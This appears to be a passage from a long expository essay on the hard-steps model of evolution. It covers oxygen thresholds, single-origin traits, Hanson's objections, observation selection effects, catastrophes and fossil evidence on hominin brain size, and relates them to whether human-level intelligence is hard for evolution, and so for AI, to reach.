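| Cells with nuclei | 0.001% to 0.4% of today's oxygen | By about 2.2 billion years ago | By about 1.65 billion years ago |
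| Animals | Perhaps 0.1% to 1% of today's oxygen | Disputed | Before 540 million years ago |
| Humans | 53% to 59% of today's oxygen | 420 to 400 million years ago | Within the last million years |

The air had almost no oxygen until the Great Oxidation Event, 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago. Oxygen then probably stayed at or below a tenth of its present level for more than a billion years. People in the highest permanent settlements live on little more than half the oxygen available at sea level, and this sets the threshold for humans. Fires in the open need about 88% of today's level, so an industrial society needs more oxygen than its members do. Earth probably reached both levels at around the same time, so people could have lived here for only the last 9% of its history.

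The evidence is weaker for the other steps. By some estimates, Earth had enough oxygen for animals hundreds of millions of years before the first animal fossils. A little oxygen may have been worse than none. In one experiment, clumps of yeast grew much larger with no oxygen, or with 72% of today's level, than with 27%. But the ancestors of animals, unlike yeast, probably had whip-like flagella that could drive fresh water past their cells. Some chemical evidence suggests that the early seas were too hot for the bacteria that carry out photosynthesis, but many climate modellers estimate that the seas were 0 to 40°C, cool enough for these bacteria.

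The start of a window is the earliest date at which a step could happen, but the step may still have been hard after that. The oldest fossils of complex cells date from about 500 million years after the oxygen those cells needed became available, and humans appeared some 400 million years after the air became breathable. If it stays breathable for another billion years, we arrived about 29% of the way through our window. A single hard step would happen at least that early 29% of the time, so the date is compatible with either a hard step in a shorter window or an easy step. Ozone, nutrients or plate tectonics might explain the rest of the delay, but Mills and colleagues work out the timing mainly for oxygen.

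Their explanation also depends on the environment changing reliably. Oxygen may have built up within about 100,000 years of the first oxygen-producing photosynthesis, or only hundreds of millions of years later, after changes in Earth's crust and volcanoes. Mills and colleagues argue that it would eventually have built up on Earth in either case. On a planet with a different mass or chemistry, oxygen might never accumulate. If Earth's oxygen was a fluke, the hard steps were geological rather than biological.

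### Why a trait might have only one known origin

Biologists often treat a trait as improbable if it is known to have evolved only once (a *single-origin trait*). Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr concluded that they were "not at all improbable". Each of the five candidate steps, by contrast, traces back to a single surviving lineage.

Mills and colleagues point out that this pattern has three possible explanations. The trait may really be improbable. The first lineage to gain it may have kept others out by occupying the niche, which ecologists call a *priority effect*. Or the trait may have evolved several times, with all but one of the lineages lost from the record.

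The best-studied example of a priority effect is the use of light for energy, which evolved at least 3.5 billion years ago and has only two known origins. Some organisms use chlorophyll and others use retinal, a pigment also found in the human eye. Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026), in *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, modelled how much energy each system yields. The chlorophyll system is bulky but gets more energy from dim light. The retinal system is a single small protein that yields more energy for its size in bright light. It gains the advantage at roughly a tenth of full sunlight, close to the level at which retinal becomes unusually common in the ocean. Together the two systems cover the whole range of light levels, so a third would start out worse than one of them at every level and soon die out.

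A successful lineage can also destroy the conditions in which it arose. *The Cosmic Zoo*, a 2016 paper on the chances of complex life, lists this as one of its models and calls it "pulling up the ladder". Life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, which photosynthesis later changed permanently. Charles Darwin suggested a simpler obstacle to life starting again. In a letter that Burnetti and colleagues quote, he wrote that any new living matter would now be "instantly devoured or absorbed".

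In 2006 the palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij looked for signs that innovations thought to be unique had also evolved at other times and left no trace. He compared 23 innovations that biologists considered unique, such as the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, with 55 that had evolved repeatedly, such as ears and venom injection. Live Science reported that most of the unique ones were more than half a billion years old, while many of the repeated ones appeared much later. Vermeij also found that lineages which had evolved a repeated trait fairly recently were often tiny, and between half and three-quarters of those with a fossil record had five or fewer species. Small groups die out easily, and after a billion years nobody would know they had existed.

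A simple calculation shows how misleading this could be. Suppose a trait evolved ten times, and each lineage had a 10% chance of leaving descendants today. If at least one lineage survived, the chance that only one did is about 59%. Ten is a reasonable figure, since the palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine estimated that life itself could have begun at least ten times and left only one surviving line.

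*Paulinella chromatophora*, a single-celled amoeba, is a living example of an origin whose evidence could easily have been lost. The ancestors of plants and most algae gained photosynthesis more than a billion years ago by absorbing a bacterium, and biologists long regarded this as a unique event. *Paulinella* did the same with a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. It has three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised its fossils as a second origin. *Paulinella* also gained photosynthesis in a world already full of algae, which shows that priority effects don't always prevent later origins.

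Lost origins may not explain all of Vermeij's pattern. In later work with Tracy Thomson, described by UC Davis, he found that early molluscs evolved a unique trait about once every 2 million years, but that from roughly 444 million years ago the rate fell to about one every 9 million. Shells fossilise well, so missing fossils can't easily explain the whole difference. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* discusses Vermeij's study alongside another, which found that lineages reuse the same genes less often the longer ago they diverged. Both may be right, since distantly related lineages can evolve similar traits through different genes.

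Human language, the item in Vermeij's list that matters most for AI, is the exception. It is recent, so time has had little chance to erase other examples. According to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*, Vermeij thinks language is such a good idea that it would appear again if history were replayed, but his figures on ancient traits don't establish this. Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may have displaced other hominins with similar abilities. They add that traces of an industrial civilisation from hundreds of millions of years ago might be absent or hard to recognise. That is a fair point about geology, but it isn't evidence that such a civilisation existed.

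If the first lineage to evolve a trait always prevents others from evolving it, we will know of one origin whether the trait was easy or nearly impossible to evolve. The likelihood of observing a single origin is then 1 on both hypotheses, so a single origin is no evidence about difficulty. Mills and colleagues have therefore weakened an argument for hard steps, but they haven't given one for easy steps. They also acknowledge a problem for their view, which predicts that when an environmental barrier lifts, several lineages that were ready for the change will normally make it at about the same time. To explain a single origin, they must suppose that one lineage took over very quickly or that the others vanished.

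### Hanson's objections

Hanson replied to a draft in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and added a note when the final version appeared in February 2025. He divides the steps towards advanced life into four kinds:

- **Enable:** some condition has to change first, such as the level of oxygen.
- **Delay:** a process has to run for a roughly fixed time.
- **Try-try:** a search goes on with a constant chance of success per year. Carter's hard steps are try-try steps with very long expected waits.
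- **Try-once:** the outcome is settled once, for good or ill. A planet that forms with the wrong chemistry doesn't get another go.

In these terms, Mills and colleagues want to replace hard try-try steps with enabling and delay steps. Hanson grants that this could be right for any particular step, because nobody knows enough to rule it out, but he doubts that it can explain the overall pattern. His first reason is the even spacing of the steps. The gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. Mills and colleagues give these figures themselves and accept that the figures make the hard-steps model more plausible, but they don't explain why a series of environmental windows should have opened at such regular intervals.

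But the spacing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the dates are rough and random gaps are usually much less even. If all five steps were hard, the longest of the four gaps would be at most three times the shortest only about 10% of the time, and at most twice the shortest about 3% of the time.

Hanson puts more weight on a second regularity, which is that the typical gap is about as long as the time Earth has left, roughly a billion years. The hard-steps model predicts this match on average. Without hard steps, he can see it only as a remarkable coincidence. Mills and colleagues explain why humans came late, but not why the remaining time should resemble the earlier gaps. They suggest that evolution may run faster on other planets, and that humans came late because Earth's environment changed slowly. We would then be unusually late among intelligent species, which is another coincidence.

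Even the hard-steps model gives only a 43% chance that the time remaining will be within a factor of two of the average gap, because individual gaps vary so much. If the environmental model gave such a match a 10% chance, the evidence would favour hard steps by about 4 to 1. A good geological reason to prefer the environmental model could outweigh that.

Hanson's remaining objection is that we see no alien civilisations. He estimates that civilisations which expand and become visible from far away arise about once per million galaxies, or once per $2 \times 10^{17}$ stars at 200 billion stars per galaxy. If there are no hard try-try steps, Hanson says, some very large try-once steps would have to account for nearly all of that improbability.

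The published paper does discuss try-once conditions, such as a planet's mass and its distance from its star, but it also predicts that signs of technology will be common on Earth-like planets of sufficient age. Hanson infers in his note that most of the improbability would then have to lie ahead of us, between our level and visible expansion, unless such expansion is impossible. His complaint that Mills and colleagues never mention this is a little unfair, since they describe the general possibility in a box, where civilisations destroy themselves or an older species suppresses newcomers. They also report that most people who search for alien signals aren't puzzled by the silence, because they have searched so little of the sky. This is a reasonable answer about faint radio signals, but less so about civilisations that would be conspicuous across galaxies. Mills and colleagues don't say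 which explanation goes with their own model.

Nor does the empty sky show whether the improbability lies in the evolution of intelligence or somewhere else.

### Codes and their interpreters

Mikhail Prokopenko and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that both the usual lists of hard steps and the five candidates miss the important cases. They think the real bottlenecks were the genetic code and symbolic language, because in each case a code and the means of interpreting it had to arise together. Cells use molecular machinery to turn genes into proteins, and they build that machinery from instructions in the genes. The genes and the machinery are of little use without each other. Similarly, a word is useless to a speaker unless listeners share a way of understanding it, and they acquire much of that understanding through language.

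Let $C$ be the code and $I$ the interpreter. The code specifies the interpreter, $I = f(C)$, and the living system that the interpreter helps to build preserves the code, $C = g(I)$. A lasting pair has to satisfy both conditions at once:

$$C^* = g(f(C^*)), \qquad I^* = f(g(I^*)).$$

Prokopenko and colleagues suspect that the path to such a pair passes through an unstable balance, like that of a ball on a saddle, which rolls towards the middle from the front or back but rolls off if pushed slightly sideways. With language, the instability would come from the link between communication and trust. People who understand one another can hunt large animals together, but anyone who doubts that the others will turn up does better to catch something small alone. Once cooperation breaks down, people have less reason to maintain their shared signals, and without those signals cooperation is harder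 to restart.

Carter's model assumes a constant chance of success, but Prokopenko and colleagues think the chance may disappear. Early life might have come to depend on RNA, a relative of DNA that can also speed up chemical reactions, and lost its route to a code for proteins. If the code can arise only early, it will be early on every planet that has it, however few those are. Kipping's odds of 13 to 1 in favour of a fast origin of life depend on a constant rate, so they couldn't be used as evidence against such a bottleneck.

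Something similar could have happened with animal communication. A honeybee's dance tells other bees where to find food, but a bee can't place one message inside another, or say that the food is *not* there. Prokopenko and colleagues suggest that as a species becomes better adapted to its own way of communicating, natural selection becomes less likely to take it across the threshold. They don't infer that other species are incapable of language.

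They call all this a conjecture. They have not simulated either transition in detail or estimated its probability, and simple games with unstable equilibria show only that such a bottleneck is possible. They also warn that they may be mistaking peculiarities of the one known history of life for general rules. If language developed through a series of small, useful improvements, as some linguists and biologists believe, there may have been no bottleneck.

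### What further evidence would show

Telescope observations of other planets can test part of this dispute without the selection effect. Mills and colleagues expect that if the origin of life is a hard step, few Earth-like planets will have gases produced by living things. If life starts easily but oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step, they expect many to show signs of life but no oxygen. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-free, low-oxygen and oxygen-rich worlds should all be common, and a planet's age may determine which kind it is.

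A modest sample would be informative. If astronomers examined thirty suitable planets as old as Earth and found no oxygen on any of them, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than one in ten such planets has it. That would be strong evidence against a dependable sequence of windows, but weak evidence about intelligence.

Finding plenty of oxygen on other planets would support Mills and colleagues on the early steps, but it could make the last step look harder. If the early steps are easy, the absence of any sign of other civilisations would have to be explained by the evolution of animals, the evolution of intelligence or what happens to civilisations afterwards. Only signs of technology elsewhere would be direct evidence of whether intelligence evolves easily.

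Each further independent origin found on Earth would remove one candidate for a hard step. Some fossils between 2.5 billion and 540 million years old, which palaeontologists now class as early complex cells, may come from separate mergers of different microbes. If somebody showed that, the cell nucleus would no longer look like a hard step. A second origin late in the sequence, such as symbolic language evolving in another species, would give more support to the feasibility argument's premise that human-level intelligence is not hard for evolution to produce.

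That premise is true if Mills and colleagues are right about all five steps. If Hanson is right, it depends on which steps were hard, and the steps before the first brains matter little for AI. The conjecture about language is the most damaging to the premise, because it puts a bottleneck between clever animals and people. If the conjecture is correct, anyone trying to evolve intelligence in a simulation would have to get past that bottleneck, but an AI system trained on human writing would not, because people have already supplied the language. Even if there was no bottleneck, animals lived with enough oxygen to make fire for some 400 million years before any of them learned to do so.

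## How selection affects the apparent speed of the transition

Animals existed for hundreds of millions of years before any of them made fire, but the descendants of the first fire-makers reached the Moon within about a million years. In hindsight, this looks like a long stall followed by a jump, and part of that pattern would appear on any planet with observers to look for it.

### Waits that had to be short

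In the hard-steps model, on planets where intelligence evolves, each hard step takes about the same time on average, however improbable it was. Suppose the last step became possible 600 million years ago, when large animals appeared, and Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, giving the step a window of 1.6 billion years. If the expected wait for the step is 10 billion years, it happens within the window on about 15% of planets in Earth's position, after an average of 780 million years. If the expected wait is a million times longer, it happens within the window on only one planet in six million, but the average wait on those planets is still just 800 million years. Earth's wait of 600 million years would be ordinary in both cases, so we can't use it to tell which expected wait is correct.

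Cancer involves a similar selection effect, but researchers can also observe the cells that don't become cancerous. Hanson and colleagues note that a model with the same mathematics, first proposed in 1953, is now standard in cancer research. A human cancer typically needs six or seven mutations in one cell, and each would take much longer than a lifetime, on average, to occur in any given cell. But a body has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40% of people develop cancer. The healthy cells around a tumour show that these mutations don't come easily, but someone who studied only tumours would find that every mutation had occurred within a few decades and might think they did.

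### A record that ends at the threshold

A species can study its own origins only once it is clever enough, and it will probably do so soon afterwards. People took up farming about 12,000 years ago and evolutionary biology less than 200 years ago. Whatever change made science possible therefore lies at the recent end of the record, with almost nothing after it. This would be true whether the change had taken six million years or six hundred million, so its recency doesn't show that it was sudden. Nor can anyone see from such a record whether the rise was about to level off. (The gap between humans and other living apes also looks wider because the species in between died out.)

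Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky go further and conclude that humans are close to the minimum intelligence that can start a civilisation. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called us "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization".

A post on the blog Technically Exists (2018) argues that we should be barely above the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation. Primate intelligence has been rising for about 5 million years, while civilisation has transformed the world in 12,000, too short a time for evolution to make more than minor changes. If a less intelligent ancestor had been able to start a civilisation, it would have done so, and its descendants would have studied their history with roughly that ancestor's intelligence. If intelligence rose steadily, 12,000 years would account for only about a quarter of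 one percent of the rise.

If this is right, evolution was still improving brains when civilisation overtook it, so the human level is not a natural ceiling. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) adds that people are used to a scale of intelligence from "village idiot" to "Einstein", so an AI improving below the bottom of that scale seems not to be improving at all.

The argument doesn't show how far intelligence could exceed ours. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* raises the possibility that brains made of neurons are approaching a physical limit. If that limit is close to the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation, humans could be near both. Such a limit need not apply to computers.

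One weak assumption is that civilisation follows promptly once a species is clever enough. *How minimal is our intelligence?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes the timing mainly to climate and crops. Cities need grain that people can store through bad years, and the Fertile Crescent of the Middle East had an unusual variety of suitable grasses. Farming became established there once the climate settled after the last glacial period. Peoples on separate continents also began farming within a few thousand years of one another, and they are unlikely to have all become cleverer at once.

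The post also gives a speculative explanation for why nobody built cities in the previous warm period, between 130,000 and 110,000 years ago. In this account, people still depended on fish for a fatty acid that the developing brain needs. About 80,000 years ago they acquired a gene for making this fatty acid from other foods, which let them leave the lakes and rivers of central Africa.

A delay of this kind would add little overshoot if intelligence rose steadily. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old. Even if its first members could have started a civilisation in a better climate, 300,000 years is only 6% of a steady 5-million-year climb. The overshoot could be larger if intelligence rose in bursts, or if evolution has recently been fast. Yudkowsky mentions a 2007 study which found that human genetic change may have sped up a hundredfold since farming began. At that rate, 12,000 years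 could have produced as much change as 1.2 million years did before, though he suspects that much of it involved traits such as milk digestion and skin colour.

A more serious objection is that civilisation may have mainly needed speech, rather than a minimum level of "intelligence". People of well below average intelligence speak fluently. If speech was the main requirement, we would be near the minimum for language, but our other abilities could be well above what a civilisation requires.

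### Steps that catastrophes can undo

Carter's model assumes that a step, once taken, is permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, dropped that assumption. In their model, a planet is in state $i$ when it has completed $i$ of the $n$ steps. It moves up a state at rate $\lambda$, and catastrophes knock it back to an earlier state at rate $\mu$. Let $p_{ij}(t)$ be the probability of getting from state $i$ to state $j$ in time $t$. Among planets that finish before the habitable window $L$ closes, the probability of being in state $i$ at time $t$ is

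$$\pi_i^{*}(t) = \frac{p_{0i}(t)\,p_{in}(L-t)}{p_{0n}(L)}.$$

The numerator is the chance of reaching state $i$ by time $t$ and then finishing in the remaining time. The denominator is the chance of finishing at all.

In one model, each of six steps had an expected wait of a thousand habitable windows. Without catastrophes, the steps were evenly spaced, as in Carter's model. When frequent catastrophes could destroy life until it completed the third step, the first three steps clustered tightly near the start, and the other three were spread evenly over the remaining time. Watson had argued that the earliest steps in the history of life came too close together for more than one of them to be hard, but this doesn't follow if early life was fragile.

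The reason is that a vulnerable state survives for a time $s$ with probability $e^{-\mu s}$. If catastrophes are frequent, the successful planets are those that moved on quickly, after a wait of about

$$\frac{1}{\mu}.$$

The difficulty of the step again does not affect the wait, which now depends on how often catastrophes strike instead of on the length of the window.

Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall also considered life that becomes more fragile as it becomes more complex. Any catastrophe that kills all complex life also kills every large-brained animal, and many smaller catastrophes would kill only the large-brained animals. They tripled the catastrophe rate from the fourth wait to the fifth, and again from the fifth to the sixth. With the highest rates they tried and a window of 5.5 billion years, the last three waits average about 370, 150 and 50 million years. The first three waits, and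 the time left over at the end, average about 1.2 billion years each. An observer on such a planet would see evolution speeding up towards the present, although every step was equally hard.

In these calculations, catastrophes don't make any step easier, and a planet with more of them is less likely to produce observers, so the title of the University of Oxford's announcement, *Historical catastrophes may have accelerated major evolutionary changes*, is easy to misread. Nearly all the successful planets never had to repeat a hard step. The acceleration comes from the risk of a catastrophe combined with the absence of observers on planets where one struck.

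This loosens the earlier limit of about one hard step since the human and chimpanzee lines split. Shulman and Bostrom anticipated the problem but thought it was small at plausible catastrophe rates, because longer histories also give hard steps more chances to happen. For waits of 3 million years to be typical, something would have to wipe out every lineage with the latest advance about once every 3 million years. Giant asteroids are much rarer, but a small population of apes can die out from many lesser causes. How well our past shows the true rate depends on which side is right in the dispute over the anthropic shadow.

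Catastrophes might also explain our late arrival without any hard steps, if intelligence evolves easily but disasters kept setting it back. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall tested this with five easy steps, which about 97% of planets would complete in time if there were no catastrophes. They think this explanation fits Earth badly. Bursts of radiation from space, the catastrophe usually proposed, mainly threaten life on land and in shallow water, yet complex cells took more than a billion years to evolve in the oceans. The fossils also don't show disasters repeatedly interrupting the growth of brains towards human size, even though animals have had bodies big enough to carry a human-sized brain for hundreds of millions of years.

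### Dead ends

Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on every planet with animals, but only one design in a million can grow into a human-level brain. Whichever design comes first takes over the available niches and keeps the others out, so on 999,999 planets in a million, evolution is permanently stuck with the wrong design. On the remaining planet, evolution follows the normal schedule, and the inhabitants find nothing odd in their fossils. Shulman and Bostrom use a case like this to show that the dates of evolutionary steps can't reveal how unlikely it was to get the right design.

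Hanson called this a try-once step. If it succeeds with probability $q$, it multiplies a planet's chance of completing the hard steps in time by $q$. Among the planets that complete them in time, $q$ cancels, so the distribution of dates is the same whether $q$ is one half or $10^{-1000}$. All the improbability of Hard Intelligence could therefore come from a single try-once step, and better dating would not reveal it. To rule this out, biologists would have to show that other designs can also lead to intelligence, or that the first design doesn't prevent the others from evolving.

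If life can enter a dead end at any time before a hard step, the step will tend to come earlier on the planets that succeed. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modelled this with a constant rate of entry, so the successful planets were those where the step happened first. At a rate of 100 per habitable window, the average wait for the step on those planets is about a hundredth of the window, or 55 million years, even if the step would normally take a thousand windows. They suggest that simpler genetic codes may have been such a dead end, because they were easier to reach but less able to support complex life. If catastrophes often clear the dead end and let life try again, the hard steps spread out again.

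*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* proposes a bottleneck for language, which could also involve dead ends. If each species gets only one real chance at language, we can infer little from the date humans began to speak about how many other species missed their chance.

### What selection could not speed up

Observation selection can hide the difficulty of a few rare events, but it is much less able to make a long series of ordinary ones look fast. If getting from an ape to a human took 200 small improvements, one after another, each with an expected wait of a million years, the whole series would take about 200 million years on average. The chance of finishing it in 6 million years would be about one in $10^{222}$.

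Luck can't explain a fast transition here as it could with hard steps, because a planet with a billion habitable years left doesn't need luck to finish the series. Nearly every planet that started at the same time as Earth would finish, mostly within 30 million years of the expected date, so almost all observers would find that their own transition took about 200 million years. If ours took 6 million, the improvements were probably fewer or easier than we had supposed.

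Catastrophes don't change this much. If they send the whole series back to the beginning at rate $\mu$ per million years, successful runs take an average of

$$\frac{200}{1+\mu}$$

million years. To bring that down to 6 million, a disaster would have to wipe out all the progress about once every 30,000 years.

Shulman and Bostrom argue that selection could not have provided "hundreds or thousands of steps of acceleration" over the last few billion years. If hundreds of steps had all needed luck to fit into the time available, we should have evolved close to the end of it. Fossils that show long, gradual development are therefore evidence of how evolution normally works, at least over the period they cover.

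Yudkowsky infers from the hard-steps model that evolving humans from mouse-like ancestors was about as difficult as it looks. He estimates that this took 50 million years and thinks it improbable, but not impossible, that the period included a hard step. With five hard steps, the chance that the last wait was that short is about 4.5%. His inference is reasonable for steady improvement, but it doesn't exclude a hard step whose wait began before the mouse-like ancestors existed, or a dead end that our ancestors happened to avoid.

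Selection can distort a waiting time without distorting the speed of the change that follows, as the standard formulas for a single helpful mutation, which Yudkowsky gives, make clear. If the mutation raises its carriers' expected number of offspring by a fraction $s$, it has a probability of about $2s$ of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of $N$ it takes about

$$\frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

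generations to do so. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations, or some 22,000 years at 25 years per generation.

The mutation might be so rare that it appears on one planet in a billion. Observers descended from its carriers would see only that it appeared in time, so they would badly underestimate how long such a mutation usually takes to appear. But once it appeared, it would still need about 875 generations to spread, whether on their planet or any other.

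## Extinct hominins and the gap between apes and humans

Part of the apparent jump from apes to humans comes from comparing only living species. Darwin's critics objected that no known species, living or extinct, bridged the gap. Darwin replied in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874) that such gaps occur throughout the animal kingdom, for example between elephants and all other mammals, and that they "depend merely on the number of related forms which have become extinct".

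Darwin thought the mental difference between an ant and a female scale insect was greater than the difference between humans and the highest of the other mammals. The scale insect attaches herself to a plant when young, sucks its sap and never moves again, while ants build, store food and keep other insects as livestock. Yet nobody puts ants in a separate kingdom, because other insects have intermediate mental abilities. Darwin also expected the gap between humans and other living animals to widen. If people exterminated the great apes, our nearest living relative would be something like a baboon, and we would look more exceptional without having changed.

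In a made-up example, ten species have brain volumes of 400, 500, 600 millilitres and so on up to 1,300, so each differs from the next by 100 ml. If the middle eight die out, the two survivors differ by 900 ml. If each of the eight had a 90% chance of dying out, independently of the rest, all eight would be gone 43% of the time. Someone who knew only the two survivors couldn't tell from the gap whether there had once been eight species in between or none.

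### The fossils in between

Darwin had almost no fossils to fill the gap between apes and humans. We now have hundreds of fossils of *hominins*, members of the human lineage after it split from chimpanzees. The volumes and dates below come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023). The volumes are of the space inside the skull, which is slightly larger than the brain. Chimpanzees average 405 ml.

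| Species | Mean volume (ml) | Range (number of skulls) | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | 360–370 | (1) | 7 million years ago |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 387–550 (4) | 3.9 to 3.0 million years ago |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 509–687 (6) | Over 2 to 1.5 million years ago |
| Dmanisi fossils, Georgia | 640 | 546–775 (5) | 1.9 million years ago |
| *Homo ergaster*, East Africa | 825 | 750–900 (4) | Under 2 to 1.5 million years ago |
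| *Homo erectus*, Java and China | 959 | 780–1,225 (15) | 1.3 million to 110,000 years ago |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | 1,165–1,325 (6) | 600,000 to 200,000 years ago |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 1,172–1,740 (25) | At least 175,000 to 40,000 years ago |
| *Homo sapiens*, last ice age | 1,499 | 1,285–1,775 (29) | Before about 12,000 years ago |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 1,330 | (over 500) | Present |
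| *Homo naledi* | 512 | 465–560 (2) | 300,000 years ago |
| *Homo floresiensis* | 426 | (1) | 100,000 years ago |

Living humans and chimpanzees differ by 925 ml in average brain volume. From *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo heidelbergensis* in the table, the largest difference between one average and the next is 268 ml. The ranges overlap throughout, so every volume between 387 and 1,775 ml falls within at least one of them.

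Many of these species lived at the same time. East Africa 1.7 million years ago was home to the heavy-jawed *Paranthropus boisei* (with a brain of about 508 ml), *Homo habilis* (609 ml), a species often called *Homo rudolfensis* (788 ml) and *Homo ergaster* (825 ml). If these species and chimpanzees are ranked by brain size, the widest gap between neighbours is 179 ml. By 300,000 years ago, fewer species had brains of intermediate size, and the widest gap, between *Homo naledi* and the *Homo erectus* of Java, was probably 500 to 650 ml.

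The last two rows of the table don't fit a steady increase in brain size. *Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa at about the time our own species appeared, with a brain little bigger than an australopith's, and *Homo floresiensis* survived even later on an Indonesian island. Tattersall and colleagues doubt that either belongs in the genus *Homo*. Whether or not they do, hominins could evidently survive for millions of years without a large brain.

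### Gradual growth or jumps

The averages in the table could hide sudden changes. Tattersall and colleagues think they do, and that most increases came with new species. They find no trend toward larger brains in Africa between about 2 million and 900,000 years ago. A skull from Olduvai, over 1.2 million years old, held 1,067 ml, while one from Olorgesailie, at least about 300,000 years younger, held only 700 to 800 ml. Then *Homo heidelbergensis* appears with a much larger brain. Java is the main exception. The average volume there rose from 917 ml in the oldest group of skulls to 986 ml and then 1,148 ml in later ones.

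Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from 285 skulls. They split the date of each skull into two parts, the average date of its species and the skull's distance from that average, and they did the same with body mass. In simplified form, if $C$ is brain volume, $t$ the date, $m$ the logarithm of body mass, and a bar marks a species average, their model is

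$$\log C = a + b_1\,\bar t + b_2\,(t-\bar t) + c_1\,\bar m + c_2\,(m-\bar m) + \dots$$

The remaining terms allow for how closely species are related and for differences in how fast they changed. $b_1$ should capture any tendency for later species to start out with bigger brains for their bodies, while $b_2$ should capture any growth in brain size within each species over time.

Many of the dates, body masses and species labels are uncertain, so Puschel and colleagues built 1,000 versions of the data, each with a different plausible family tree, and accepted a result only if it was statistically significant in at least 95% of them. Brain size increased over time within species, faster in later species and fastest in Neanderthals. After accounting for the increase within species, they found no clear trend from earlier species to later ones, and the number of times a lineage had split did not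 predict its brain size.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tattersall and colleagues compare raw brain volumes, while Puschel and colleagues look at brain size relative to body size. In the latter's model, new species often had bigger bodies and correspondingly bigger brains, so a jump in raw volume at the start of a species is compatible with gradual growth in relative size. But 184 of the 285 skulls had no individual body mass estimate, so the model drew one at random from the range for the species.

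How much growth counts as "within" a species also depends on where one draws the line between species. Tattersall and colleagues believe that their field recognises too few species. If so, some of the apparent growth within species was really a difference between them. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) reports an earlier analysis by Du and colleagues, which found that between 64% and 88% of the growth took place within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises.

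The choice of time scale also affects whether brain growth looks gradual. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, sorted 233 skulls into intervals of 100,000 years, about the precision of their dates. He left out the heavy-jawed species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*. At this scale, brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, hardly changed again until 700,000 years ago, and then grew until the end of the last ice age. The two periods of growth look no different from random drift when the intervals are 50,000 years, and a single line drawn through all the skulls makes growth look steady throughout. People who disagree about whether the brain grew gradually may be analyzing the same skulls at different time scales.

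The most recent of these studies, *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026), found surprisingly little support for selection for larger brains. It measured the shape and size of 63 fossil skulls and 24 recent ones and compared six models of how shape and size had changed. For the main change in the shape of the braincase on the way to *Homo sapiens*, a random walk with no preferred direction received 96% of the support, and a walk with a steady direction received under 4%. For the overall size of the braincase, the best model was stasis, meaning fluctuation around a fixed average.

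That is weak evidence that selection wasn't pushing brains to grow. The line to *Homo sapiens* had only six dated groups, the first consisting of two skulls. The steady-direction model has one more parameter than the random walk, and the method penalises each extra parameter. Before the penalty, the steady-direction model fitted the main trends better. Hubbe and Harvati acknowledge this and add that they may have too few groups to test the more complicated models properly. When they dropped the oldest group from the Neanderthal line, the favoured models changed to a jump between two stable levels or an approach to an optimum. They also measured the outside of the skull, where brow ridges and muscle attachments affect the measurements.

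None of these accounts of the mode of growth includes a jump as big as the gap between apes and humans, and that matters more here than which account is right. Even if every increase came with a new species, there were several increases, each much smaller than the 925 ml that separates the living species.

### Growth in more than one lineage

Brains also grew larger in lineages other than our own. Tattersall and colleagues count at least three lineages of *Homo* in which brain size increased separately: *Homo erectus* in eastern Asia, the Neanderthals and their forerunners in Europe, and our own ancestors in Africa. In Europe, average brain size rose from 1,233 ml in a group of roughly 448,000-year-old skulls from Spain to 1,415 ml in Neanderthals.

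This evidence is largely free of the observation selection effect, because humans would be here to study fossils whether or not Neanderthals' brains had grown. Once hominins had brains of around 900 to 1,200 ml, further growth seems to have come fairly easily and probably was not a hard step.

The inference applies only to changes after the three lineages split from their common ancestor. If some improbable change in that ancestor made larger brains useful, all three would have inherited it, and they would count as one success. The lineages also weren't completely separate after the split, since hominin populations sometimes interbred and could have passed helpful genes to one another.

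### Why the others are gone

Most of the species intermediate between apes and humans disappeared long before *Homo sapiens* existed, so humans can't have caused the whole gap. In *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, van Holstein and Foley (2024) estimated when 17 hominin species began and ended, allowing for gaps in the fossil record. Apart from *Homo sapiens*, only four of them were still alive when our species appeared, roughly 300,000 years ago: *Homo erectus*, *Homo heidelbergensis*, *Homo floresiensis* and the Neanderthals. (*Homo naledi*, which isn't on their list, may have been a fifth.) Some of the earlier species may have gradually evolved into their successors, in which case the intermediate form disappeared even though every generation left descendants.

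Van Holstein and Foley also tested whether competition between hominins explains the extinctions. If species were crowding one another out, extinctions should become more frequent as the number of species rises. They found no clear relationship across hominins as a whole, which they took to suggest that climate played a larger part in extinction than in the origin of new species. Within *Homo*, extinctions were rarer when there were more species. This is evidence against general crowding, but it is weak because the estimate is based on only seven species. The test also can't rule out that one unusually dangerous species drove others extinct, because it considers only the number of species present, not which ones they were.

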